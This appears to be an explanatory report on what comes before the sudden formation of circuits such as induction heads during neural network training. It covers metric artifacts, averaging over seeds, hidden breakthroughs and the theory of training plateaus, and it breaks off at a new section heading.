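# What precedes the sudden appearance of a learned circuit in neural network training

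## What does it mean for a circuit to appear suddenly during training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Performance usually improves gradually, but on some tasks it doesn't improve for a long stretch of training, and then the network quickly masters the task. In several such cases, researchers who examined the network's internals found that a specific mechanism, called a circuit, had formed at about the same time. Researchers who study training dynamics want to know whether an event triggers such a jump or whether progress was already under way but not yet visible.

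### Loss, gradient steps and circuits

Most of the examples come from language models. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poor those predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats when the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and zero when the model gives it a probability of one.

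Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A step moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the set of all parameters after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the current batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. Each update depends only on the slope of the loss at the current parameters, so a large improvement beyond a nearly flat region has almost no effect on the next step.

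During training, engineers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, which they can test later. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) had to leave out the public OLMo models because their earliest checkpoint came after 4 billion tokens of training, when the change they were studying had probably already happened.

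Current language models are transformers, networks built in layers. Each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers, that every layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position receives. The head then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the current one. A circuit is a set of network components, often attention heads, that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, formally defines a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, with components or internal features as nodes and flows of information as edges.

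### The induction head

The best-studied circuit of this kind completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains the token A followed by B, then other material, and then A again:

A B … A

If A is followed by B early in a text and A appears again later, B is a reasonable guess for what comes next, whatever A and B are. Two attention heads in different layers can together produce that guess.

In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of B also records that A preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A and compares it with keys made from these records. The position of B matches best, so the head attends there and copies B into the prediction, which raises B's probability.

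A single ordinary attention layer cannot do this. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a head computes its attention scores only from the contents of the two positions it compares. Before any other head has acted, the position of B contains no information about the A before it.

The same paper defines an induction head by two properties, tested on a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact repeat. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on memorized knowledge of which words go together. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, checked the two-head account in small models by replacing the heads' attention scores with idealized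 ones. Exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a simple matching rule avoided about 65% of the increase and matching longer patterns another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

### The change that Olsson and colleagues observed

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, to find out when they acquired in-context learning. They defined this as the ability to predict later tokens better by using the text before them. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative difference means that the extra context helps the model more.

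For models with more than one layer, this gain stayed below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to roughly 0.4 nats in a narrow window and remained there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean. The researchers put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was perhaps 1 to 2% of training for their large models. In the small models it came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

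Induction heads appeared in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, a short stretch in which the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. The one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions fit a mechanism that copies whatever followed the last occurrence of the same token. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

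How precisely the changes can be timed depends on the model. The researchers had 200 checkpoints for the small models, about 50 million tokens apart. For the large models they had only 14 or 15, at intervals that doubled each time, and in most of these models two consecutive checkpoints fell near 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. Changes hundreds of millions of tokens apart would look simultaneous at that spacing. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the changes may share a cause, because the models may have acquired a general ability to combine heads across layers at that point, and induction heads may be only one of several results. There is causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning in small models with only attention layers, where removing these heads removed almost all of it. The evidence for the large models is mostly correlational. It also concerns Olsson and colleagues'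 broad measure of in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues note that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found a different set of heads to be responsible for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Aoyama and colleagues trained new models on web text and again found a sharp rise in induction-head scores. The point at which it occurred shifted with the batch size and the length of the texts, but not with the size of the model. The number of tokens before the rise therefore varies, and earlier reports range from 64 million to 3 billion. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a cleaner case, a small artificial task with five possible labels, two of which appear in the context. The model first learned to choose at random between those two, so it was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached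 99.99%. The stretch of random choice is a plateau, a period in which the loss hardly falls. The onset is the short span in which the circuit starts to work and the behaviour improves sharply.

The second standard case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalizes to new examples only after much more training. Researchers have studied it mainly on small arithmetic problems, such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

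### Four explanations of a jump

A sharp rise on a graph can come about in quite different ways.

The choice of metric may make a circuit's appearance look more sudden than it is. Accuracy counts only the model's top answer, so it doesn't change when the correct token rises from last place among 50,257 candidates to second. Aoyama and colleagues give this example to explain why accuracy in one of their models rose slightly later than the other scores. But in the same run, the correct token's average rank and the attention heads' scores also changed abruptly, so the use of accuracy cannot fully explain the suddenness.

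Before a circuit suddenly appears, the network may have been making hidden progress, which means moving toward a working circuit while loss and accuracy stay flat. Barez and colleagues cite grokking as the clearest example because internal measurements rise during the plateau.

A circuit may appear suddenly because it needs several parts to be in place at once. An induction head has nothing useful to match without a previous-token head's records of preceding tokens, and those records don't help the induction circuit until a later head reads them. The behaviour therefore appears only once both heads are working, even if each develops at an unremarkable pace.

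An event may also have triggered the jump, such as a change in the learning rate, a new mixture of data or an unusual batch. Olsson and colleagues looked for a scheduled change that matched their window and concluded that none explained it. In the small models, a planned reduction in weight decay, a pressure that keeps parameters small, came at about 5 billion tokens, too late to matter. The gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training lasted until 1.5 billion tokens and overlapped with the window, so it is less firmly ruled out. A single passage of training text is unlikely to be the cause. Although the models in a series received the same data in the same order, small models trained on a different collection, made up only of books, went through the same change.

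These explanations are not mutually exclusive. For example, a hypothetical circuit has two heads, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and its output is the product of the two strengths. Each head's strength increases by 0.2 every thousand training steps, and a test counts an answer as correct once the output exceeds 0.5.

| Training steps | Strength of each head | Output of the circuit | Test score |
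|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |

The test score jumps at about step 3,540, although both heads grew at a constant rate throughout. The pass mark turns a gradual rise in the output into a jump in the score, the score doesn't show the earlier growth, and the output, as a product, stays low until both heads are fairly strong. Now suppose someone doubles the heads' growth rate at step 3,000. The jump comes at about step 3,270, and an observer who connects it with the doubling has found a real cause of its timing. All four explanations are then true of the same curve. If the doubling had come at step 500, the score would have stayed at zero for another 1,500 steps, so even a real cause has an immediate effect on the score only when the network is nearly ready.

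### Trigger, precondition and precursor

"What came before the jump" can thus mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

A trigger is a discrete event near the onset without which the jump would not have happened when it did. In the invented case, the jump would still have happened without the trigger, but some 270 steps later. To show that an event was a trigger, an experimenter has to repeat the run without it and find that the onset moves.

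A precondition is something that must be true for the circuit to form. For an ordinary transformer, a second attention layer is a precondition of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues confirmed the reason by changing the architecture so that one layer could do what normally takes two. Suitable data is another precondition. When Aoyama and colleagues cut their training texts to 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. Longer training does not help if a precondition is missing. Even when it is met, the circuit may take a long time to form, so a precondition by itself is little help in predicting when the circuit will form.

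A precursor is a measurable change that regularly comes before the onset, whether or not it causes the onset. Repeated observation is enough to establish one. In the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, the head scores always improved abruptly shortly before the model's recall did, which makes those scores a precursor of the behaviour. A precursor can be useful for forecasting even if suppressing it would not affect the onset.

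One fact can fill more than one of these roles. A previous-token head that regularly strengthens before the induction head would be a precursor, and also a precondition if the circuit needs it. Repetition in the data is a precondition that usually holds from the first training step. But if an engineer added repetitive text only halfway through a run, when the rest of the network was ready, adding it would be a trigger.

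Latent pressure is this report's own term for what pushes the parts to form a circuit while the circuit is still useless. It means the reduction in loss that the finished circuit would bring, which the gradient reflects only weakly while parts are missing. In the invented circuit, the output could still rise by 0.96 at step 1,000, but strengthening one head by 0.01 adds only 0.002 because the other head's strength is 0.2. At step 4,000, the same improvement adds 0.008. If the other head's strength were zero, the improvement would add nothing. The table assumes constant growth, but heads that depended on this gradient alone would strengthen slowly at first and faster as their partners improved.

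## How much of the suddenness comes from the way it is measured?

The pass mark in the invented two-head circuit turned a steady rise into a jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the same argument about published results on emergent abilities in real language models. Earlier researchers had defined these as abilities that small models lack and large models have. Each point on a graph of such an ability is a different, fully trained model, so a jump between model sizes doesn't show whether any single model learned the skill quickly or slowly. The arithmetic of the argument also applies to graphs of one model during training, but Schaeffer and colleagues tested it only across model sizes.

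### All-or-nothing scores

Their model starts from the loss per token and supposes that it falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, that probability is p = exp(−loss), which also changes smoothly. Now suppose an answer has n tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If errors at different tokens are independent, then:

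share of answers fully correct ≈ pⁿ

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ n(1 − p)

For a ten-token answer, the two measures give very different pictures of the same improvement.

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

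The slope of pⁿ is npⁿ⁻¹, so raising per-token accuracy by one percentage point adds about 1.3 points to the score when accuracy is 0.80 and about 9 points when it is near 0.99. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede. Errors probably come in groups, since one missed carry can make two digits wrong, and that would make the true curve less steep than pⁿ.

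A small test set exaggerates the suddenness. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets a ten-token answer fully right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test and look completely unable to do the task.

Multiple-choice grading is even more abrupt. A question scores 0 until the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option, and then it scores 1. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, changes as the correct option's probability rises, even before it overtakes the others.

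Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored exact answers, accuracy on four- or five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that all the models did better than chance even on exact answers. But the smooth curve has only four points, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

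They also surveyed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a benchmark with more than 200 tasks. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-annotated list. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Finally, they produced jumps on purpose with autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but counting only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff made the larger networks seem to suddenly acquire an ability.

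The BIG-Bench survey's screening statistic can miss a sudden jump. This statistic, the emergence score, divides the total change in performance by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring model sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most people would call the last step a jump. The hand-annotated list and the LaMDA comparison don't depend on this statistic.

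### Checkpoint spacing and time axes

Within one training run, widely spaced checkpoints can make a change look sudden, as a hard pass mark can. If a skill improves steadily over 2,000 steps and an engineer saves a checkpoint every 5,000, the graph can show failure at one checkpoint and mastery at the next. The gap between those checkpoints is only an upper limit on how long the change took. Olsson and colleagues had far more checkpoints for their small models than for their large ones, so the small models are better evidence of a sharp change.

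A logarithmic time axis distorts a curve even when checkpoints are dense. Such an axis gives the same width to steps 100 to 1,000 as to steps 10,000 to 100,000. If y is the score and t the number of steps, the slope on the graph is

dy/d(ln t) = t · dy/dt

so a constant rate of improvement looks steeper the later it occurs. Take a score that climbs in a straight line from 0 to 100% over 100,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the second half of the climb fits into the last 6% of the width and looks like a late surge.

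A linear axis compresses early changes. A rise between steps 100 and 1,000 takes up less than 1% of the width of a 100,000-step graph and looks nearly vertical, even though the total number of training steps grew tenfold during the rise. Whether the change counts as sudden depends on whether it is judged by the number of steps it took or by how that number compares with the training before it. The step count is also an imperfect measure of training progress, because the optimizer can move the parameters further in some steps than in others. That possibility needs a separate test.

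### Averages over seeds

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial parameters and the order of its data. Researchers often average results over several seeds to reduce noise, but this works badly if each run either has the skill or lacks it. Suppose ten runs each go from 0 to 100% in a single step, the first at step 11,000, the second at 12,000, and so on up to 20,000. Their average climbs gradually, by ten points every thousand steps, even though each run improves all at once. If only six runs ever learn the skill, the average ends at 60%, a score that no run has.

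Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern across model sizes. They trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed a high group and a low group. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually.

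A study with one run per size can make that gradual shift look like a jump. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% between two sizes, the most likely result of a single run changes from failure to success. Such a study can also show no jump. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues picked out one seed whose scores rose abruptly with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line, with the same data and settings. The same seed produces unrelated starting parameters at different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

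Highly successful runs did appear abruptly once the addition models had three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task, which makes it a precondition as defined earlier. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who saw one run per size could place the minimum too high.

The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over answers. This measure changes continuously when the token losses do, so the two groups aren't an effect of exact-match scoring.

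A similar split appeared in Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with 0.5 billion parameters, when researchers made 80 versions of it, each with the final attention layer and output layer reset to random values. They then continued training each version on a mix of news text and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With 5% MMLU data, most of the models scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 models scored roughly 25% or higher. The models' losses on MMLU were also split at the 10% mix, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single group (p < 0.001). The models started with most of their pretrained parameters in common, so the experiment can't show how much fully independent runs of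 a large model would differ.

These results all describe models at the end of training. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025) on timing within a run, who found that models acquire representations at largely consistent points in training across seeds. The two findings are compatible, because seeds may matter most when a model has barely enough capacity or data for a skill, and Zhao and colleagues chose such conditions deliberately.

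### Averages over data can hide a jump

The overall loss is an average over many tokens that depend on different skills. If a hundred skills are learned suddenly, at different times, and each lowers the loss by 0.01 nats, the loss falls smoothly by one nat in total.

Researchers can look for such jumps by tracking the loss on each token separately. According to Barez and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this for one million held-out tokens across five pretraining runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points in different runs, which random noise would not produce.

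Predicting even one token may depend on several skills. To predict a digit in a sum, a model must add the digits in that column and know whether to carry a one from the column to the right. If it learns these skills at different times, the token's loss mixes both changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to separate them. POLCA divides the change in each token's loss among directions in parameter space, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to many parameters.

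The method first chooses the directions by computing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves, at regular checkpoints. At each one, it finds the direction of greatest curvature that is perpendicular to all those already chosen. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect such directions to matter for what the model is learning. Some only reflect the parameters swinging back and forth, so the method discards any direction along which the average loss doesn't fall over training.

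It then works out how much of each token's change in loss came from movement along each direction. For token x, direction b and the step from one checkpoint to the next, this is approximately

[b · ∇L(x; θₜ)] × [b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)] + a curvature correction

The first bracket is the slope of this token's loss along b, and the second is the distance the parameters moved along b. If the slope is −0.5 and the distance is 0.1, the movement along b lowered the loss by about 0.05 nats. Summing these changes over training gives a separate curve for each token and direction.

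Finally, the researchers drop the tokens for which a direction raised the loss, and an algorithm groups the remaining tokens whose curves along that direction have similar shapes. They place each curve's breakthrough at the step where the change over the next interval most exceeds the change over the previous one. They call a breakthrough hidden if the group's average breakthrough step comes after the ordinary loss has flattened. On a falling curve, the formula as printed picks the point where the fall levels off, so a drop that began shortly before the ordinary loss flattened could also count as hidden.

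They tried POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew which output digits involved a carry, so they could check the groups of tokens it found. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered the position of the digit (ones, tens, hundreds or thousands) but not the carry. In the best of those groups for carrying, 51% of tokens involved a carry, only slightly more than the 45% of random digit pairs that sum to ten or more. With POLCA, 97% of tokens in the best group involved a carry.

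Hidden breakthroughs, meaning here those dated after step 1,000, appeared in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups from ordinary loss. With random perpendicular directions instead, the POLCA share fell to 3.1%, although the best group was still 90% carries.

The second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that passed the filter, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical label could describe. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" came after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction changed suddenly while its ordinary loss remained smooth. This is weaker evidence than the carry result because nobody knew the right answer in advance and the researchers refined the labels by hand.

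A hidden breakthrough is a sudden change in one component of the loss. Other components can offset it, so the model's predictions may improve gradually throughout training. The method also requires frequent checkpoints, at most 20 steps apart for the addition model and 200 for the Wikipedia model, which would take substantial resources for a large model.

### Which jumps survive a continuous measure?

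*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not ruling out real ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested their explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, by plotting the performance of training checkpoints against pretraining loss. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain value, so using continuous metrics did not remove the threshold.

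That result shows a real flat stretch followed by a real rise. It doesn't show how many training steps the rise took, because a model whose loss is falling slowly may take a long time to pass the threshold. It also doesn't show that the model gained knowledge suddenly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on MMLU to learning the answer format, and a model that can't use the format will do badly on any metric computed from its choices, even if it knows the answers.

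Modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet are other candidates for jumps across model sizes that the metric doesn't explain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that discontinuities in both remain after a change of metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that coincide in several continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and the divergence between probability distributions. This agreement makes it less likely that the breaks are an artifact of any one measure, though word length and vocabulary are too closely related to count as independent evidence.

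For induction heads, the evidence is stronger and comes from within single runs. The sharp change appears in measures that have no pass-fail threshold. Olsson and colleagues saw it in the loss, and Aoyama and colleagues saw it in the correct token's average rank and the heads' attention scores.

Some all-or-nothing scores are also appropriate. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, even if every other digit is right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether emergence is a mirage depends partly on what a metric means for mastery of the task. For a user, the jump from 11% to 90% in the table is a real change in what the model can do. But it is poor evidence about the mechanism, because a steady decline in token errors is enough to produce it.

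A smooth curve is equally limited evidence about the mechanism, because it can be the sum of many abrupt changes, as in the addition model, or the average of runs that each jumped. A sharp curve on a continuous measure is ambiguous too, because such a measure can make a steady change look sudden. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens by giving each a raw score and converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between the scores, correct minus incorrect, rises at a constant rate from −8 to 8 over 1,600 steps. The correct token's probability, 1/(1 + e^(−difference)), stays below 10% for the first 580 steps, climbs to 90% over the next 440 and then levels off. Over the same 1,600 steps, the loss falls almost in a straight line from 8 nats to below 1 and then flattens.

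## Can steady training produce a jump without any trigger?

In the example of two competing tokens, the score difference rose at a constant rate by assumption. Growth is seldom constant in a network with more than one layer, because the gradient on each layer depends on the strength of the others. Even in a network with only two weights, this dependence can produce a long plateau and then a fast rise while the data, the learning rate and all other training conditions stay the same.

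### A network with two weights

The network multiplies a number x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. The correct output is x itself, which means that ab has to grow to 1. If the inputs have mean zero and variance 1, half the mean squared error is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

The mathematics is simpler if the gradient steps become infinitely small. Theorists call this limit gradient flow. Time t then stands for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 one unit of time is 100 steps. The weights change at the rates

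da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

and each weight's speed is therefore proportional to the other weight. If both start at the same small positive value, they stay equal, and the strength of the connection, u = ab, obeys

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

From a starting strength u₀, the solution is

u(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/u₀ − 1)e^(−2t))

In 2014, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved networks of this kind, called linear networks because they have no nonlinear functions between their several layers. Nam, Lee and colleagues use that solution in *Position* (2025) to explain sudden learning in other networks.

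| Starting strength | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.000001 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 2.2 |

The second run starts a thousand times weaker and takes twice as long to reach half strength, but its rise takes the same time as the first run's. While u is small, 1 − u is close to 1, so the strength grows exponentially, doubling every 0.35 units of time. The second run needs about ten doublings, or 3.45 units, to grow from a millionth to a thousandth, where the first run started. It then follows the same curve as the first, because the growth rate depends on u but not on t. In general, the time to reach half strength is ½ ln(1/u₀ − 1), which grows as the starting strength u₀ shrinks. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ½ ln 81 ≈ 2.2 units whatever the starting strength.

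During those first 3.45 units, the strength in the second run grows a thousandfold while the loss falls by only 0.2%. On a graph of the logarithm of u, this hidden progress would appear as a straight line through the whole plateau.

A network with a single weight θ, which follows dθ/dt = 1 − θ, learns fastest at the very beginning and reaches half strength after 0.7 units even when it starts from zero. Its rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units, the same as in the two-layer network. The second layer therefore doesn't speed up the rise here, but it adds a flat stretch beforehand that makes the rise look sudden.

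The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Under gradient flow, a run that started exactly at this point would stay there, so the jump requires a nonzero starting strength. A small random initial value can provide it, and no later trigger is needed.

The same equations can produce several jumps in a row. Suppose the network has two input features, each with its own pair of weights starting at a strength of 0.000001, and the second feature has a quarter of the variance of the first. The second pair then learns at a quarter of the speed. The first feature reaches 90% at time 8.0, and the second doesn't reach 10% until time 23.2. The loss drops, stays almost flat for about 15 units of time and drops again. The second drop is caused by a slow growth rate that applied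 from the first step, so someone searching the training log around that drop wouldn't find the cause there.

Nam and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on a set of parity tasks, in which a network must determine whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Some tasks appeared much more often than others in training. A model built from pairs of weights, calibrated only on the first skill, closely matched the order and timing of the jumps as an ordinary two-layer network learned the later skills. But the model doesn't explain how the ordinary network learns which bits matter, because the researchers gave the model a ready-made function for each parity.

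### Attention that has to wait for the weights

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of feedback in a simplified attention layer. Attention is sparse when a head puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, as previous-token heads and induction heads do.

In their task, the input is a sequence of T tokens, each a vector of d random numbers, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last token. The layer takes a weighted average of all the tokens and multiplies it by a matrix. The layer has to learn which position matters and what the transformation is. Each position has its own adjustable attention score that doesn't depend on the token there, which keeps the mathematics tractable.

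If attention starts out uniform and the matrix starts at zero, two numbers describe the whole of training. The first, w, measures how far the matrix has moved towards the correct transformation, and ends near √d. The second, Δa, is the attention score of the last position minus the score of any other. The share of attention on the last token is then

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa))

which starts at 1/T. Under gradient flow the two numbers obey

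dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) · [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1))]

In each equation the first term comes from the relevant token and the second from the noise of all the others.

At the start w is zero, so both terms in the second equation are zero and attention doesn't move. A matrix of zeros turns every token into zero, so it makes no difference where the attention goes. The matrix moves first, but its signal is weak because only 1/T of the average comes from the relevant token. Its initial speed is 1/(T√d), or 1/4,096 for 512 tokens of 64 dimensions. Once w is above zero, attention begins to shift towards the last token. This strengthens the signal for the matrix, and a better matrix in turn strengthens the signal for attention.

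Early in training, with time measured in units of T√d and written s, the solution is approximately

w = sinh(s), Δa = cosh(s) − 1

At s = 0.1, w has reached about 0.1 and Δa only 0.005.

To estimate the length of the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues extended this early approximation until the loss had fallen by a fraction ε:

t ≈ (T√d / 2) · ln(2εT√d)

The wait is thus of order T√d · ln(T√d). In simulations, they counted the plateau as over when the loss reached a fifth of its starting value, and they fitted this law to its length:

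plateau = 1.51 · T^0.99 · d^0.49

Doubling the length of the sequence about doubles the wait, and quadrupling the dimension does nearly the same.

The fitted exponents are close to those of T√d alone. With the logarithm, the exponent on T would be about 1.1. The logarithm arises because the approximation treats attention as a linear function of Δa, when it really grows exponentially. As long as the last token's share is small, α is close to e^Δa/T, and for large T and d the equations reduce to

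dw/ds = e^Δa, dΔa/ds = w · e^Δa

Dividing the second by the first gives Δa = w²/2. The time until both quantities grow without bound is the integral of e^(−w²/2) from zero to infinity, which is √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, again in units of T√d. For 512 tokens of 64 dimensions, this gives a wait of about 5,100, close to the 5,600 given by the fitted law. The formula with the logarithm gives about 18,000 for the same drop in loss, so it is more useful for estimating how the wait scales than for predicting its length.

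Gradient flow leaves out the randomness of real training, so Zucchet and colleagues also trained the simplified layer with random batches of 32 examples and a random starting matrix, using five seeds. The two equations still described the loss, the attention and the matrix accurately, so no unusual batch is needed to explain when the jump came.

### Repetition in the data shortens the wait

If the relevant token appears B times in a sequence of length T, uniform attention already gives its copies a combined share of B/T. The theory predicts that this shortens the plateau by a factor of B, and in the simulations the plateau's length scaled as B^−0.99.

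Repetition across examples works differently. Here a fraction p of the training sequences have the same special token in the last position. The matrix learns quickly how to transform that one token, which is enough to start moving attention. The increased attention then speeds up learning for all other tokens. The predicted length of the plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With 64 dimensions, using the special token in a tenth of the sequences shortens the wait before the jump by about 17%, and using it in half of them shortens it by 75%. The jump also comes earlier on test sequences without repetition. But the advantage is temporary, because the matrix gets less training on the other directions and takes longer to learn them precisely.

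Neither kind of repetition is a trigger in these experiments, because the statistics of the data stay the same throughout training. The data still largely determine when the jump comes.

### How far this carries over to ordinary transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token appeared at a random position and an extra input feature marked it. The transformer was standard except that it had no layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors. They used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and kept the learning rate constant.

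The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply, but the fitted law changed to 0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^−0.80. The dimension now mattered more than the theory predicts and the sequence length less. In separate runs with one layer and one head, they compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on random batches. The fitted exponents imply these effects on the wait:

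| Setting | Doubling the sequence length | Doubling the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified layer, gradient flow | 2.0 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| One-layer transformer, SGD | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |

SGD was up to almost 100 times slower than Adam on the hardest versions. In a task where the relevant token was always in the same place, the exponent on T fell from 0.58 to about 0.3. Repetition across examples still made the jump happen earlier, but no power law described its effect accurately. The theory thus correctly predicts the shape of the curve and the direction of each effect for these transformers, but its exponents would give poor predictions of the wait in a new setting.

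The last experiment is closer to language. The input is a list of letter pairs such as YI AX UR ZY CA, followed by a query such as Z, and the model must answer with the letter that came after Z, which is Y. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head. Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer models and measured the time until accuracy reached 5%, which grew as

N_tokens^0.79 · N_pairs^2.25

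where N_tokens is the size of the vocabulary and N_pairs the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait almost five times as long. The researchers suspect that the exponent is so high because two attention patterns in different layers have to form together and each adds to it, but they did not test this. Both patterns did sharpen at the same time, and accuracy rose in a single jump.

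Repetition within the context made the jump happen up to four times sooner, and repetition across examples made it happen up to twice as soon. But when the query appears several times in the context, a model can often answer correctly by picking the most frequent value, which fails on examples without repetition. With heavy repetition, accuracy on those examples began to rise only late in training, much as in grokking.

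All these fits relate waiting times to the settings of a run. They are consistent with the feedback account but don't distinguish it from other explanations. Doing so would require intervening on attention during the plateau.

### How the wait depends on depth

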